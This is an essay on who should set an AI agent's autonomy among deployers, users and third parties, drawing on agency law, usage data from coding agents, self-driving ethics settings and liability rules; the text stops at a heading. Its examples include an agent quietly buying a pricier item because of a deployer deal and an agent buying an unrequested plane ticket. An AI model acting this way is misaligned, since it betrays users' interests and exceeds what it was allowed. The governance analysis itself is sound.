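# Who should set an AI agent's autonomy when deployers, users and affected third parties disagree

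## What is being set, and who disagrees

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as sending messages, buying things or editing files. Businesses use agents in customer service, sales and office administration, and individuals use them to shop, book travel and write software. Somebody has to decide how much an agent does before a person checks what it is doing. It can ask for approval before every step, ask only before the serious ones, or complete the whole task alone. The institution that runs the agent, the person who gives it work and the people affected by the results may each prefer a different arrangement, and there is no settled answer on whose preference should count.

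The word "agent" has no agreed meaning either. Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two AI companies' definitions in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Both definitions require independence, so software that stopped for approval at every step would hardly count as an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent more simply, as any AI system with tools that let it act. This definition better suits a dispute over autonomy settings because it leaves open how often a person must approve the agent's actions.

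### Capability, reach and autonomy

People discussing an agent's autonomy often conflate how capable the agent is, what it can reach, and how far it may act without approval. Capability is how hard a goal the agent can handle, and across how many kinds of task. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades goal complexity and generality separately from autonomy. Reach depends on tools and access. An agent connected to a payment system can do things that an agent with only a calculator cannot, however good either agent's model is.

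Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, call reach "agency" and define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, since a developer can choose how often an agent asks its user for input without changing its model or tools.

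Usage data give this some support. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its coding agent, works before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, as one would expect if it came from users choosing to allow more rather than from new models being able to do more. Anthropic concedes that duration is a rough measure, since a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

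Deployers, users and third parties disagree here only about how far an agent may act without approval, though the other two properties affect which answer is sensible. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, accept the distinction but argue that designers cannot set an agent's autonomy independently of what it can access. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances a person has to catch its mistakes, so a deployer who wants a hands-off agent has reason to limit its access. A stronger model relaxes this constraint because it may make so few errors that requiring approval adds little. These points do not settle who should set the agent's autonomy.

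### Five levels, defined by the user's role

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by what is left for the user to do. To keep everything else constant, they imagine a single model, set of tools, computer and request. The request is for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request |
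|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, and runs nothing until the user agrees |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan that the user edits directly, then reads reports while the user analyses data; the user can take over its work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks which parts of the literature deserve a closer look; the user can pause it and request changes but cannot take over |
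| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a login screen or needs a key for an analysis tool, and then asks |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report with code and charts; the user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch |

("Operator" at level 1 means the user. Some other sources use the same word for the company that deploys an agent.)

A product rarely operates at only one level. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used agents and found chat assistants mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents work at level 1 or 2 while an employee designs the agent and approves each piece of the design. Once the business switches the agent on, it often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a changed database entry, with nobody present.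 A person therefore has the most control at the design stage, and that person works for the deployer.

The scale is less useful in a dispute among several parties because it includes only the user, whom Feng and colleagues define as whoever issues the initial request. It leaves out a company that picks the level for its customers and a person who made no request but bears the result. Even the autonomy certificates they propose, which an outside body would use to cap an agent's level, define the cap by the user's role. The levels also combine several things. Between levels 2 and 3 the user loses the power to take over, while between levels 3 and 4 the main change is how often the agent consults the user. Two parties could easily agree about one of these and disagree about the other.

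### The parts of a setting, and who can change them

An autonomy setting consists of rules for what an agent may do without a person's approval, when it must ask, and who can stop it. These rules are easier to argue about separately.

Scope of action is the set of things the agent may do on its own. It is usually narrower than reach, since an agent may hold a customer's card details and still need permission to spend. Many proposals set the limit at actions that nobody can undo. Safin and Balta point out that reversibility is a property of the action and doesn't depend on who authorises it. A customer's approval does not make a non-refundable ticket refundable. But a designer can add a provisional stage, so that the agent places a hold or writes a draft before making the irreversible commitment. An agent that asks only before irreversible steps might seldom ask. In a sample of nearly a million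 actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. However, almost half of that sample was software work, and an agent that buys tickets would presumably take irreversible steps far more often.

At a checkpoint, the agent must stop and get approval. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, which occur at a fixed step whatever the agent has produced, from escalation, in which the agent decides that it should not proceed. They describe a public body whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. The designers considered having an expert confirm every dispatch, but dropped the idea as the sorting became more accurate. Instead, they had the agent refer documents to an expert whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. This saves labour, but it also moves part of the decision about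 when to involve a person from the designers to the agent. Anthropic found something similar in Claude Code, which stopped to ask for clarification on complex tasks more often than users interrupted it.

The ability to stop a running agent matters most when there are few checkpoints. Experienced Claude Code users seem to rely less on approving each step and more on interrupting. Full automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% among the most experienced, while the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Only people who can stop an agent can make that change. Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop controls for 20 of their 30 agents. Four agents had no documented controls despite running unattended, and on some business platforms the only option was to stop all agents or withdraw the deployment. A customer of a business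 on such a platform could not stop just the agent handling her case, and would have to persuade the business to stop all of its agents.

Who can change these settings depends on the software. In Claude Code, a well-documented case, the developer, Anthropic, chooses the mode each session starts in. In February 2026 new users had to approve each action by hand, but since August most have started in "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. *Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's documentation for the product, also lists actions that no mode approves automatically. An organisation's administrators can switch auto mode off for all their staff. Within those limits, the user picks the mode and can change it mid-session with a keystroke. A separate mechanism, the sandbox, controls what an action can reach once it runs.

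OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes two ways a deployer can control the settings of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. "Managed defaults" only set the values each session starts with, while "requirements" bind the user, so an administrator can forbid the mode in which Codex never asks for approval. However, if Codex can neither find a valid stored copy of requirements set through OpenAI's cloud service nor fetch a new one, it runs without them.

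Both products are for people who work at a terminal. A customer of a bank or travel agency has only the controls the company chose to build, which may be none. People outside the transaction have no controls in any of these systems.

### The parties

The developer builds the AI model, the deployer puts an agent into service, and the user gives it a task. The deployer and the user can each be a principal, a person or organization that the agent acts for and takes instructions from. An agent with two principals needs an order of priority between them, which developers supply through an "instruction hierarchy". Anyone else affected by the agent's actions is a third party. A third party that deals with the agent directly, such as a shop or hotel, is a counterparty, and a person who is affected without dealing with it is a bystander.

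Counterparties can influence an agent's autonomy in one rough way, by refusing to deal with it. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers. An airline does not have to accept an autonomy setting just because the deployer and user have agreed on it. But a counterparty can refuse only if it knows it is dealing with an agent, and 21 of the 30 products in the 2025 index had no documented practice of disclosing this by default to users or third parties. Bystanders cannot refuse, because they have no dealings to break off.

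One person or company often fills several of these roles. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT's agent. Someone who runs an open-source agent on her own computer is both deployer and user, so only third parties, such as her neighbours, correspondents and trading partners, can disagree with her about the setting.

An employer whose staff are the users is a harder case. The company deploys the agent, pays for it and usually owns the work, so it is also a principal, and the employee who types the instruction is partly relaying the company's purposes. Letting administrators override users therefore seems much more natural when the users are staff than when they are customers. The employee still has a stake, because the agent's prompts interrupt her working day and she may be blamed for its mistakes. When an incoming email starts the agent, the user is effectively whoever wrote the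 trigger, possibly months earlier, and the sender is a third party who may not know that her email started anything.

### A travel company's rebooking agent

For example, a travel company runs an agent that rebooks trips when flights change. Ana asks it to rebook a trip she shares with Ben, who has given no instruction and may not know the agent exists. The company is the deployer, Ana is the user and Ben is a bystander. The airline and the hotel are counterparties, but the example doesn't include their costs.

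The agent has three possible settings. Under A, it asks Ana before every step. Under B, it asks only before irreversible steps, and under C, it never asks. On Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale, A is at the low end, B roughly corresponds to the level where the user is an approver, and C to the level where the user is an observer.

All the figures that follow are invented. The chance of an error, say a new flight on a day when Ben cannot travel, is 1% under A, 2% under B and 5% under C. An error costs Ana 40 euros, Ben 100 and the company 10. Being interrupted costs Ana the equivalent of 6 euros under A, 1 under B and nothing under C. Waiting for her replies costs the company 3 euros under A, 1 under B and nothing under C. Each party's expected cost is the cost to it of any interruption or waiting, plus the chance of an error times what an error costs it.

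| Expected cost in euros | A: asks before every step | B: asks before irreversible steps | C: never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 + 0.01 × 40 = 6.4 | 1 + 0.02 × 40 = **1.8** | 0 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.0 |
| Company | 3 + 0.01 × 10 = 3.1 | 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.2 | 0 + 0.05 × 10 = **0.5** |
| Ben | 0.01 × 100 = **1** | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 |

Ana wants B, the company wants C and Ben wants A. Each preference is reasonable, but takes into account only the effects on the party who holds it. Setting A is little trouble for Ben because the agent interrupts Ana, not him. It also protects him only indirectly, because Ana checks each step and may not know which days he is free. The company bears 10 euros of a 150-euro mistake.

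### Facts, interests and the right to decide

Some of the parties' disagreement may be factual. Ana prefers B to C by 20 cents because she believes the error rate under C is 5%. If the company showed her that it was below 4.5%, C would cost her less than 1.8 euros and she would side with the company.

It is also uncertain whether asking a person reduces errors at all. Anthropic published a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions, each with one prompt asking them to approve a clearly dangerous command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports that only 13.6% of the testers refused, whereas the automatic reviewer would have blocked 89% of the commands. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, finds this believable because people who must click "OK" every few steps stop reading. Ana might well do better when checking the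 dates of her own holiday than paid testers did with technical commands. But suppose that she did not, and that the error rate were 2% under every setting. Ana's costs would then be 6.8, 1.8 and 0.8 euros, and both she and the company would want C. Ben would expect to lose 2 euros under every setting and would have no reason to prefer one, so the dispute would end even though nobody's interests had changed.

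With the original error rates, more evidence would not resolve the disagreement. Ana, Ben and the company could all accept the rates of 1%, 2% and 5% and still rank the settings differently, because an error costs Ben ten times what it costs the company and only Ana bears the cost of interruptions. The company would prefer B to C, however, if an error cost it more than about 33 euros.

People can also disagree about who has the right to decide, even when they agree on everything else. American Airlines has a tool that predicts which passengers will miss a connection and rebooks them in advance. In August 2026 it rebooked the newspaper columnist Marc Thiessen, who wrote to the airline: "Since when do you change my itinerary without asking?" Elliott (2026), in *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?*, describes the exchange that followed, which included all three kinds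 of disagreement. One was about facts. The airline credits the technology with cutting the average delay to a passenger's final destination by 25% since 2023, but the predictions are sometimes wrong. Thiessen's connecting flight was also late, as was that of another passenger, Beverly Hallberg, who spent part of a long wait on the tarmac phoning to restore her booking. Another disagreement was about interests. Experienced travellers replied to Thiessen that early rebooking frees seats for other people, which is a fair point. But Thiessen's own question was about who had the right to decide. He had given the tool no task, which puts him closer to Ben's position than to Ana's. He could have accepted the 25% figure, and even the new itinerary, and still thought that the airline should have asked him first.

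## The user's claim to decide

Thiessen thought the airline should have asked him because the trip was his. Ana could likewise tell the travel company that because the holiday is hers, she should decide how much the agent does before checking with her.

1. People may run their own affairs.
2. An agent that carries out a user's task acts in the user's affairs.
3. So the user should set how freely the agent acts.

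The conclusion follows only if running one's affairs includes deciding how much of them to hand over, as it seems to. Someone who may book her own flights may also ask a friend to do it, and may tell the friend to call before paying. But the argument is stronger when the user wants the agent to have less autonomy than when she wants it to have more. If Ana wants the agent to ask first and the company has it buy a ticket in her name anyway, the company has acted in her affairs without her permission. If she wants the agent never to ask and the company insists on one confirmation, it has only declined to offer the service in the form she wants, and she can still book the flight herself.

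### Paternalism and reasonable disagreement

One support for the argument is anti-paternalism, the objection to overriding a competent adult's choice for her own good. Suppose the company made its agent ask before every step because it thought customers were careless. Ana's expected cost would rise from 1.8 to 6.4 euros, nearly all of it from interruptions, and the company would have replaced her view of what safety is worth with its own. But the company actually wants setting C, under which the agent never asks, because C saves it 70 cents compared with B. The anti-paternalism objection doesn't apply to that preference, because the company isn't trying to protect anyone. Ana can still complain about whose interests the agent serves.

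The liberal ideal of neutrality also supports the user's claim to decide. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes this ideal when discussing whether an artificial agent stands in for its user or for the people who design and regulate it. Companies and governments should not impose one answer to a moral trade-off on everybody when reasonable people disagree about it. They can avoid this by leaving each person a sphere in which she decides for herself.

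Autonomy settings seem well suited to this treatment, because travellers differ in how much they mind interruptions and surprises. If Ana valued the trouble of answering the agent's question under B at 2 euros instead of 1, her expected cost would be 2.8 euros under B and 2.0 under C, and she would choose C. She would not be making a mistake in either case. The company cannot easily know which kind of customer she is unless it lets her choose.

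### The duty of loyalty

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, also supports the user's claim to decide. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of the American rules, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) starts from this definition to ask when an AI agent must go back to its user for consent.

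In agency law, the principal's control over the agent supports the user's claim most directly. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a human agent whose principal tells him to send a document overnight for no more than $100. He may choose the courier, because the law gives him implied authority to do what he reasonably understands the task to require. If he spends $150 without authority, he owes the principal the extra $50. A principal who says nothing about a detail therefore leaves her agent some discretion, which she can reduce with an instruction such as "Ask me before you pay."

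An agent must also be loyal, which means that everything he does in the role must be for the principal's benefit. If she sends him to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and he finds them for $9,000, he may not keep the difference. Riedl and Desai think AI agents complicate this duty because the company that deploys the agent can influence what it does. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the deployer has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's budget and she may never learn of the cheaper offer, but a human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

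A deployer's instruction about when to ask the user could breach the duty in the same way. Suppose the travel company tells its agent never to consult Ana, because waiting for her replies costs money. Compared with B, never consulting her saves the company 70 cents and costs Ana 20 cents. A human agent who kept quiet for that reason would be putting the company's interests ahead of hers, even if he found her a good flight.

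The analogy is limited because software cannot agree to be anyone's agent, and the financial and criminal penalties that discipline human agents don't work on it. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, therefore use agency law to specify harms that designers should avoid, and advise against applying it directly to software. They find that computer science's current account of agents leaves out loyalty and conflicts of interest.

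Ana's claim to the agent's loyalty also depends on whose agent it is. Her claim is strong if the travel company offers her a personal travel assistant, and much weaker if the agent is plainly an automated version of the company's service desk. A clerk at that desk owes loyalty to her employer, and customers don't expect her to put them first on every point. In either case, loyalty to Ana doesn't protect Ben's interests.

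### Whose affairs are they?

Ana's argument is weakest where it assumes that the agent acts only in her affairs, because her task also changes Ben's trip. Thoma points out that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately theirs to make. If the company protected Ben by making the agent ask before every step, Ana might find this annoying or excessive, but she could not call it paternalistic.

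In this invented example, an error costs the two travellers 140 euros in total, and Ben bears 100 of that. By choosing B over A, Ana saves herself 4.6 euros and adds 1 euro to Ben's expected cost. This may well be a reasonable trade, but the decision also concerns Ben because part of the money at risk is his.

An effect on somebody else cannot be enough to take a decision away from the user, since almost everything people do affects others. If Ana takes the last seat on a flight, a stranger has to travel later, but the seat was still hers to buy. Ben's position is different from the stranger's because the agent will change a booking that is partly his. Delegating a task to software does not give Ana any power over Ben that she lacked before. If she would have needed his agreement to move his flight by telephone, she needs it before telling an agent to move it. If he has left all the arrangements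 to her, she can pass that authority on to the agent.

On this view, Ana has a good claim to decide her own seat, her own spending and how often the agent disturbs her. She has a weaker claim to decide the day they both fly. An autonomy setting for the whole task covers all of these, so the argument from self-determination cannot justify letting her choose that setting alone.

### Ethics settings for self-driving cars

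A similar question arose in the 2010s, when philosophers and lawyers debated who should decide how a self-driving car behaves in an unavoidable crash. The philosopher Jason Millar invented the "tunnel problem", in which a car must either kill a child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its driver. In *An ethical dilemma* (Robohub, 2014), he compared the driver to a patient. Doctors may not make end-of-life decisions for patients who can make their own, and he thought a designer who fixed the car's response would be guilty of "paternalism by design".

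Millar argued in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) that Steve, the man in the car, should decide because "his life, not the life of the manufacturer, is directly at risk". This is a good reason to prefer Steve to the manufacturer, but the child's life is at risk too, and the child has no say. A patient who refuses treatment usually endangers only herself, whereas Steve's setting determines whether he or the child dies.

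Millar thought there were limits on what owners could choose. According to a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, his view depended on the tunnel case having no right answer, and he considered some possible programs absurd. The owner's choice surely needs some limit, but Steve's autonomy cannot explain where that limit comes from.

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagined a control that would let the passenger of a self-driving car choose whose life it favours, and worked out who would be liable. The altruistic setting favours people outside the car, the egoistic setting favours the passenger, and the impartial setting gives them equal weight. A finer version lets the passenger assign her own life a weight between 0 and 1, with the remainder going to the third party. The car multiplies each person's weight by their chance of dying and takes the course with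 the lower result.

Suppose the passenger sets the knob to give her own life a weight of 0.6 and the pedestrian's 0.4, and the car chooses the action with the lower weighted risk of death. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing her, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of death were 70%, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would go straight. With equal weights it would still have swerved, since 0.25 is less than 0.35, so the pedestrian faces the 70% chance of death because of a setting chosen by a stranger.

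Contissa and colleagues limit the passenger's power. When her own life is not at stake, her setting has no effect and the car minimises deaths. When it is, the defence of necessity might excuse her from criminal liability for preferring herself, but she could still owe compensation, and they expect insurers would charge more for an egoistic setting. A programmer who made the same choice for her would have a weaker defence, since he was never in danger. That difference is a large part of their case for leaving the decision to the passenger, but it doesn't apply to the rebooking agent, because Ana isn't in danger either. Necessity does not excuse imposing risks on Ben to give her fewer interruptions.

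The philosopher Patrick Lin objected more generally, in *Here's a terrible idea*, that an ethics setting merely moves responsibility from the manufacturer to the customer, who may then have caused a foreseen injury with some premeditation.

### The case for a mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that society should impose one ethics setting on every car, and that this would be in the owners' own interest. They reasoned that owners who choose their own settings face a collective-action problem, in which each person does what is best for herself and everyone ends up worse off. The problem arises even with two car owners, who each choose a considerate or a selfish setting. The first number in each cell is the first owner's payoff, the second is the other's, and higher is better.

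| | Second owner considerate | Second owner selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **First owner considerate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First owner selfish** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second owner is considerate, the first gets 4 points by being selfish and 3 by being considerate. If the second owner is selfish, the first gets 2 by being selfish and 1 by being considerate. The first owner gets one more point by being selfish in both cases, and so does the second, so both choose to be selfish and get 2 each. A rule that forced both to be considerate would give each of them 3.

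Both owners therefore have a selfish reason to accept the rule. The rule is hard to call paternalistic, since it protects each owner from the other's choice. Thoma adds that it need not violate liberal neutrality either. Finding a principle that everyone can accept is a way to respect disagreement, as is letting people decide within their own spheres.

Whether the rebooking agent creates such a problem depends on the numbers. With the original figures it does not, because Ana chooses B for herself and B is also best for someone who is the companion as often as the user. Her costs in the two roles add up to 3.8 euros under B, 7.4 under A and 7.0 under C. But if an interruption under B cost the user 1.5 euros, B would cost her 2.3 euros and C would still cost 2.0, so she would prefer C.

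Now suppose Ana and Ben take turns, so that each rebooks one shared trip and is the companion on another. If both choose B, each expects to lose 4.3 euros over the two trips. If both choose C, each expects to lose 7.0 euros. If only one chooses C, that person expects to lose 4.0 euros and the other 7.3. Each therefore saves 0.3 euros by choosing C, whatever the other does, but if both choose C, each expects to lose 2.7 euros more than if both had chosen B. Both would be better off with a rule that forbids C.

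This argument works only when people take turns using the agent and being affected by it. If Ben never uses the agent, he has no selfish setting to give up, and Ana gets nothing in return for protecting him. Any case for restricting her must then rest on what she owes him. Likewise, a car passenger who is often a pedestrian has more to gain from a rule that protects pedestrians than one who is always driven.

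People may also reject a rule that would benefit them. Contissa and colleagues describe surveys from 2015 in which participants approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. These preferences match those in the game, yet most participants also seemed to disapprove of a law requiring the impartial setting. If self-driving cars were safer than human drivers, such a law might increase deaths by putting many people off using them.

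*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have neither personal nor mandatory ethics settings. Even if that is right for cars, an agent's autonomy can't be left unset in the same way, because an agent with no rule requiring it to ask is free to act without asking. Somebody has to choose how much autonomy the agent has, and leaving a default in place is one way of choosing.

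Legislators can also decide part of the question. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* reports that Germany's law forbids cars from taking personal characteristics into account when a risk to human life is unavoidable, but does not define those characteristics. An owner presumably could not set her car to favour the young over the old, even if she sincerely believed it should.

### How users set autonomy in practice

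Ana's claim would matter less if users didn't want to control their agents or never used the controls. The best evidence on this is about Claude Code. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic analysed complete Claude Code sessions and, separately, 998,481 individual actions by agents using its public API. Privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading the records, so they had Claude classify them and checked the results against internal data where they could.

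The share of sessions with full automatic approval roughly doubled as users gained experience, and interruptions also rose. The approval figures compare users with fewer than 50 sessions with those who had reached about 750, all of whom signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may be letting the agent run and stepping in only when something goes wrong, but acknowledges that they may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

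Users delegate some kinds of decisions more than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. People who knew more about the task also got more done per instruction, with the agent taking about 12 actions after each prompt from an expert and about five after one from a novice.

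Anthropic published later figures in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests to approve individual actions, although habitual clicking probably explains some of that gap. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. If Ana behaved like these users, she would want to approve the plan, including the day of travel, and leave the booking to the agent. Ben cares most about the day of travel.

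Anthropic concludes that it is too early for regulators to require particular forms of oversight, such as human approval of every action. The data partly support this, since users who could choose moved away from approving each action and still intervened. But these users are unusual, because someone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions before the study came out had averaged about five a day, while Ana might rebook a trip once a year. Programmers can also usually test the agent's work before anyone relies on it, which makes it safer to let the agent run and correct it afterwards than it would be with flights, since many rebookings would be expensive to correct.

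The study was done before auto mode became the default, when a session without approvals generally reflected somebody's choice. Such a session may now reflect only the default.

The study did not measure effects on third parties. Claude scored each action's risk from 1 to 10, but the score does not separate harm to the user from harm to others. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists concerns anyone outside the session.

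There is little evidence from outside programming. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women, six with no previous programming experience, who had built or modified their own AI companions. The women decided what their agents could remember and when the agents could contact them, and typically imposed firm limits only after something had broken down. Users who set limits this way have to notice the failure first. If the rebooking agent picks a day when Ben cannot travel, Ana may not find out until he tells her, and if he says nothing she has no reason to change the setting.

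## The deployer's claim to decide

The travel company can argue on four grounds that it should set the agent's autonomy: it owns or pays for the system, courts and customers will hold it responsible for mistakes, it knows error rates that no single user can see, and it can weigh the combined effect of many cases. Because it sees thousands of trips and Ana sees only her own, it might notice a pattern of companions stranded on the wrong day long before she did. But these grounds mostly support a right to make the agent more cautious than a user would like, and the company in the example wants to make it less cautious.

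### Ownership and payment

A business can usually decide what it sells, so the travel company may insist on a confirmation that Ana doesn't want. The company also pays for the computing and the staff who sort out failures, so it has a commercial interest in how long its agent waits for replies.

But owning a tool doesn't give the owner authority over what the tool is used on. A removal firm owns its van and may turn down a job, but it may not decide which of the customer's furniture to throw away. Likewise, the travel company needs some basis other than ownership for letting the agent move Ana's flight without asking her. Her agreement might provide one, but then the company's authority comes from her.

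Control may even create duties to the user. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) draws on the law of fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must put someone else's interests first. Companies that run AI assistants have discretion over matters important to their users, who cannot inspect the system and come to rely on it. Lange thinks the relationship becomes fiduciary only if the company also undertakes to act in the user's interest, which it can do through the assistant's design even if its contract terms deny it. The signs of such an undertaking are what the assistant is built for, how much it invites users to disclose, and how long they are meant to keep using it. A travel assistant that had stored Ana's preferences for years would show much stronger signs than a tool that rebooks one flight.

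Lange adds that when one firm develops a system and another deploys it, the duties fall on whoever has the relevant control. A travel company that decides when its agent consults Ana could not shift the duties that come with that decision onto the firm that built the model.

The company could instead say openly that the agent works for the company. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) recommends something similar for merchants: they should sell through a separate agent with an explicitly commercial role and clear disclosure, and leave general assistants on the buyer's side. Being open about this would weaken Ana's claim to the agent's loyalty, but it would not give the company more authority over her trip.

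### Responsibility for harm

A second argument is that whoever is held responsible for a result should control it. Companies that deploy agents are sometimes held responsible, as when a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund that its chatbot had wrongly promised a customer. Conventus Law's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems* describes government guidance under which organisations remain accountable for what their agents do and should set limits on those agents' autonomy.

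Often, though, several parties could have prevented the same harm. In a 2023 OpenAI paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagined a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have built a more reliable model, the deployer could have required explicit approval, the user could have kept control of purchases, and the airline could have required a human to consent to the sale. Each can blame the others, and the blame may fall on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the purchase.

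Shavit and colleagues treat accountability mainly as an incentive to reduce the likelihood and severity of harm as efficiently as possible, so they want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. They also want society to agree on baseline practices for each party, so that investigators can identify who departed from them after an accident. They do not recommend a particular division of liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economics of accident law to the same problem. Under that approach, liability should rest with the party that can reduce expected harm most cheaply, but if several parties can each reduce it, any party that faces no liability will tend to do too little.

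How much a deployer has at stake depends on the legal rule. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, illustrate the main American rules with a $100,000 injury. The victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poorer defendant 98%. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays for its own share, so the rich one owes $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $99,000 from either defendant. If the rich defendant is a deployer and the poorer one its user, this rule gives the deployer far more reason to insist on checking what the user does. A third rule, vicarious liability, makes an employer liable for its employee's entire share of the fault. Courts could treat an AI agent like an employee, and the deployer would then bear whatever blame people put on the agent.

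People don't reliably assign all of an AI system's share of the blame to its deployer. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in written cases of accidental harm involving AI, dividing fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. About 36% gave the AI system some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the deployer did not receive all of the AI's share. One participant first gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI removed, the participant gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user.

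Some of this shift is arithmetic, since removing one party's share and scaling up the rest raises every remaining share. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found blame moving to users or victims in 26 of 95 answers. Real juries deliberate and hear evidence, so their proportions may differ. Even so, if much of the blame is likely to go to other people, a deployer cannot claim control because it will bear the blame.

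Having to pay for accidents also justifies only demands for more precautions, not fewer. If Ana wanted setting C and the company feared the cost of errors, it could fairly refuse to let the agent buy tickets unasked. But its liability does not entitle it to impose C on Ana and Ben, just as a driver's insurance does not entitle him to drive faster when his passengers want him to slow down.

### Knowledge of error rates

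The company's third ground for deciding is that it knows more. Suppose Ana uses the agent once a year under setting C, where the error rate is 5%. She has a 60% chance of seeing no errors in ten years. If the rate were 2%, the chance would be 82%, so she would learn very little from ten good trips about which rate was correct. A company that handled 10,000 rebookings under C would expect about 500 errors and could estimate the rate to within about half a percentage point. Shavit and colleagues note that a deployer who adapts a system to one line of business may know more about that business than the developer or even the user.

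However, this kind of knowledge can be shared. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) imagine a menu of travel assistants that differ in how much risk they take. The developer tests each one and publishes the percentage of flights missed, the average time spent in airports and the spread of expenses. Their model is American pension regulation, which requires plans to show employees each fund's returns over one, five and ten years, next to a market benchmark. Employees then choose a fund whose performance they could never have measured themselves. If Ana can read that C goes wrong 5% of the time and B 2%, the company's better data is no longer a reason for it to choose for her.

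Publication has limits. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect records to be sparse at first, and harder to compile for agents tailored to each user than for ready-made ones. The company's data may also omit the errors that matter most here. If Ben misses the trip and complains only to Ana, or to nobody, the company records a successful rebooking. Ana also knows things the company doesn't, such as how much she minds being interrupted and perhaps which days Ben is free.

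The deployer's knowledge gives it a better claim to choose the default, because many users will never look at a menu. But it doesn't know each customer's attitude to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that someone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a carpool driver with broken rear seatbelts needs her passengers' permission to drive them, but not to arrive late because she was fixing the belts. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that excessive caution also deprives people of things they value, as when a timid financial adviser costs a client years of growth. Asking before every step burdens Ana much more than B does, so Buchak's principle seems to favour B as the default for an unknown customer, with C available on request, at least where no companion is affected.

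### The moral proxy problem

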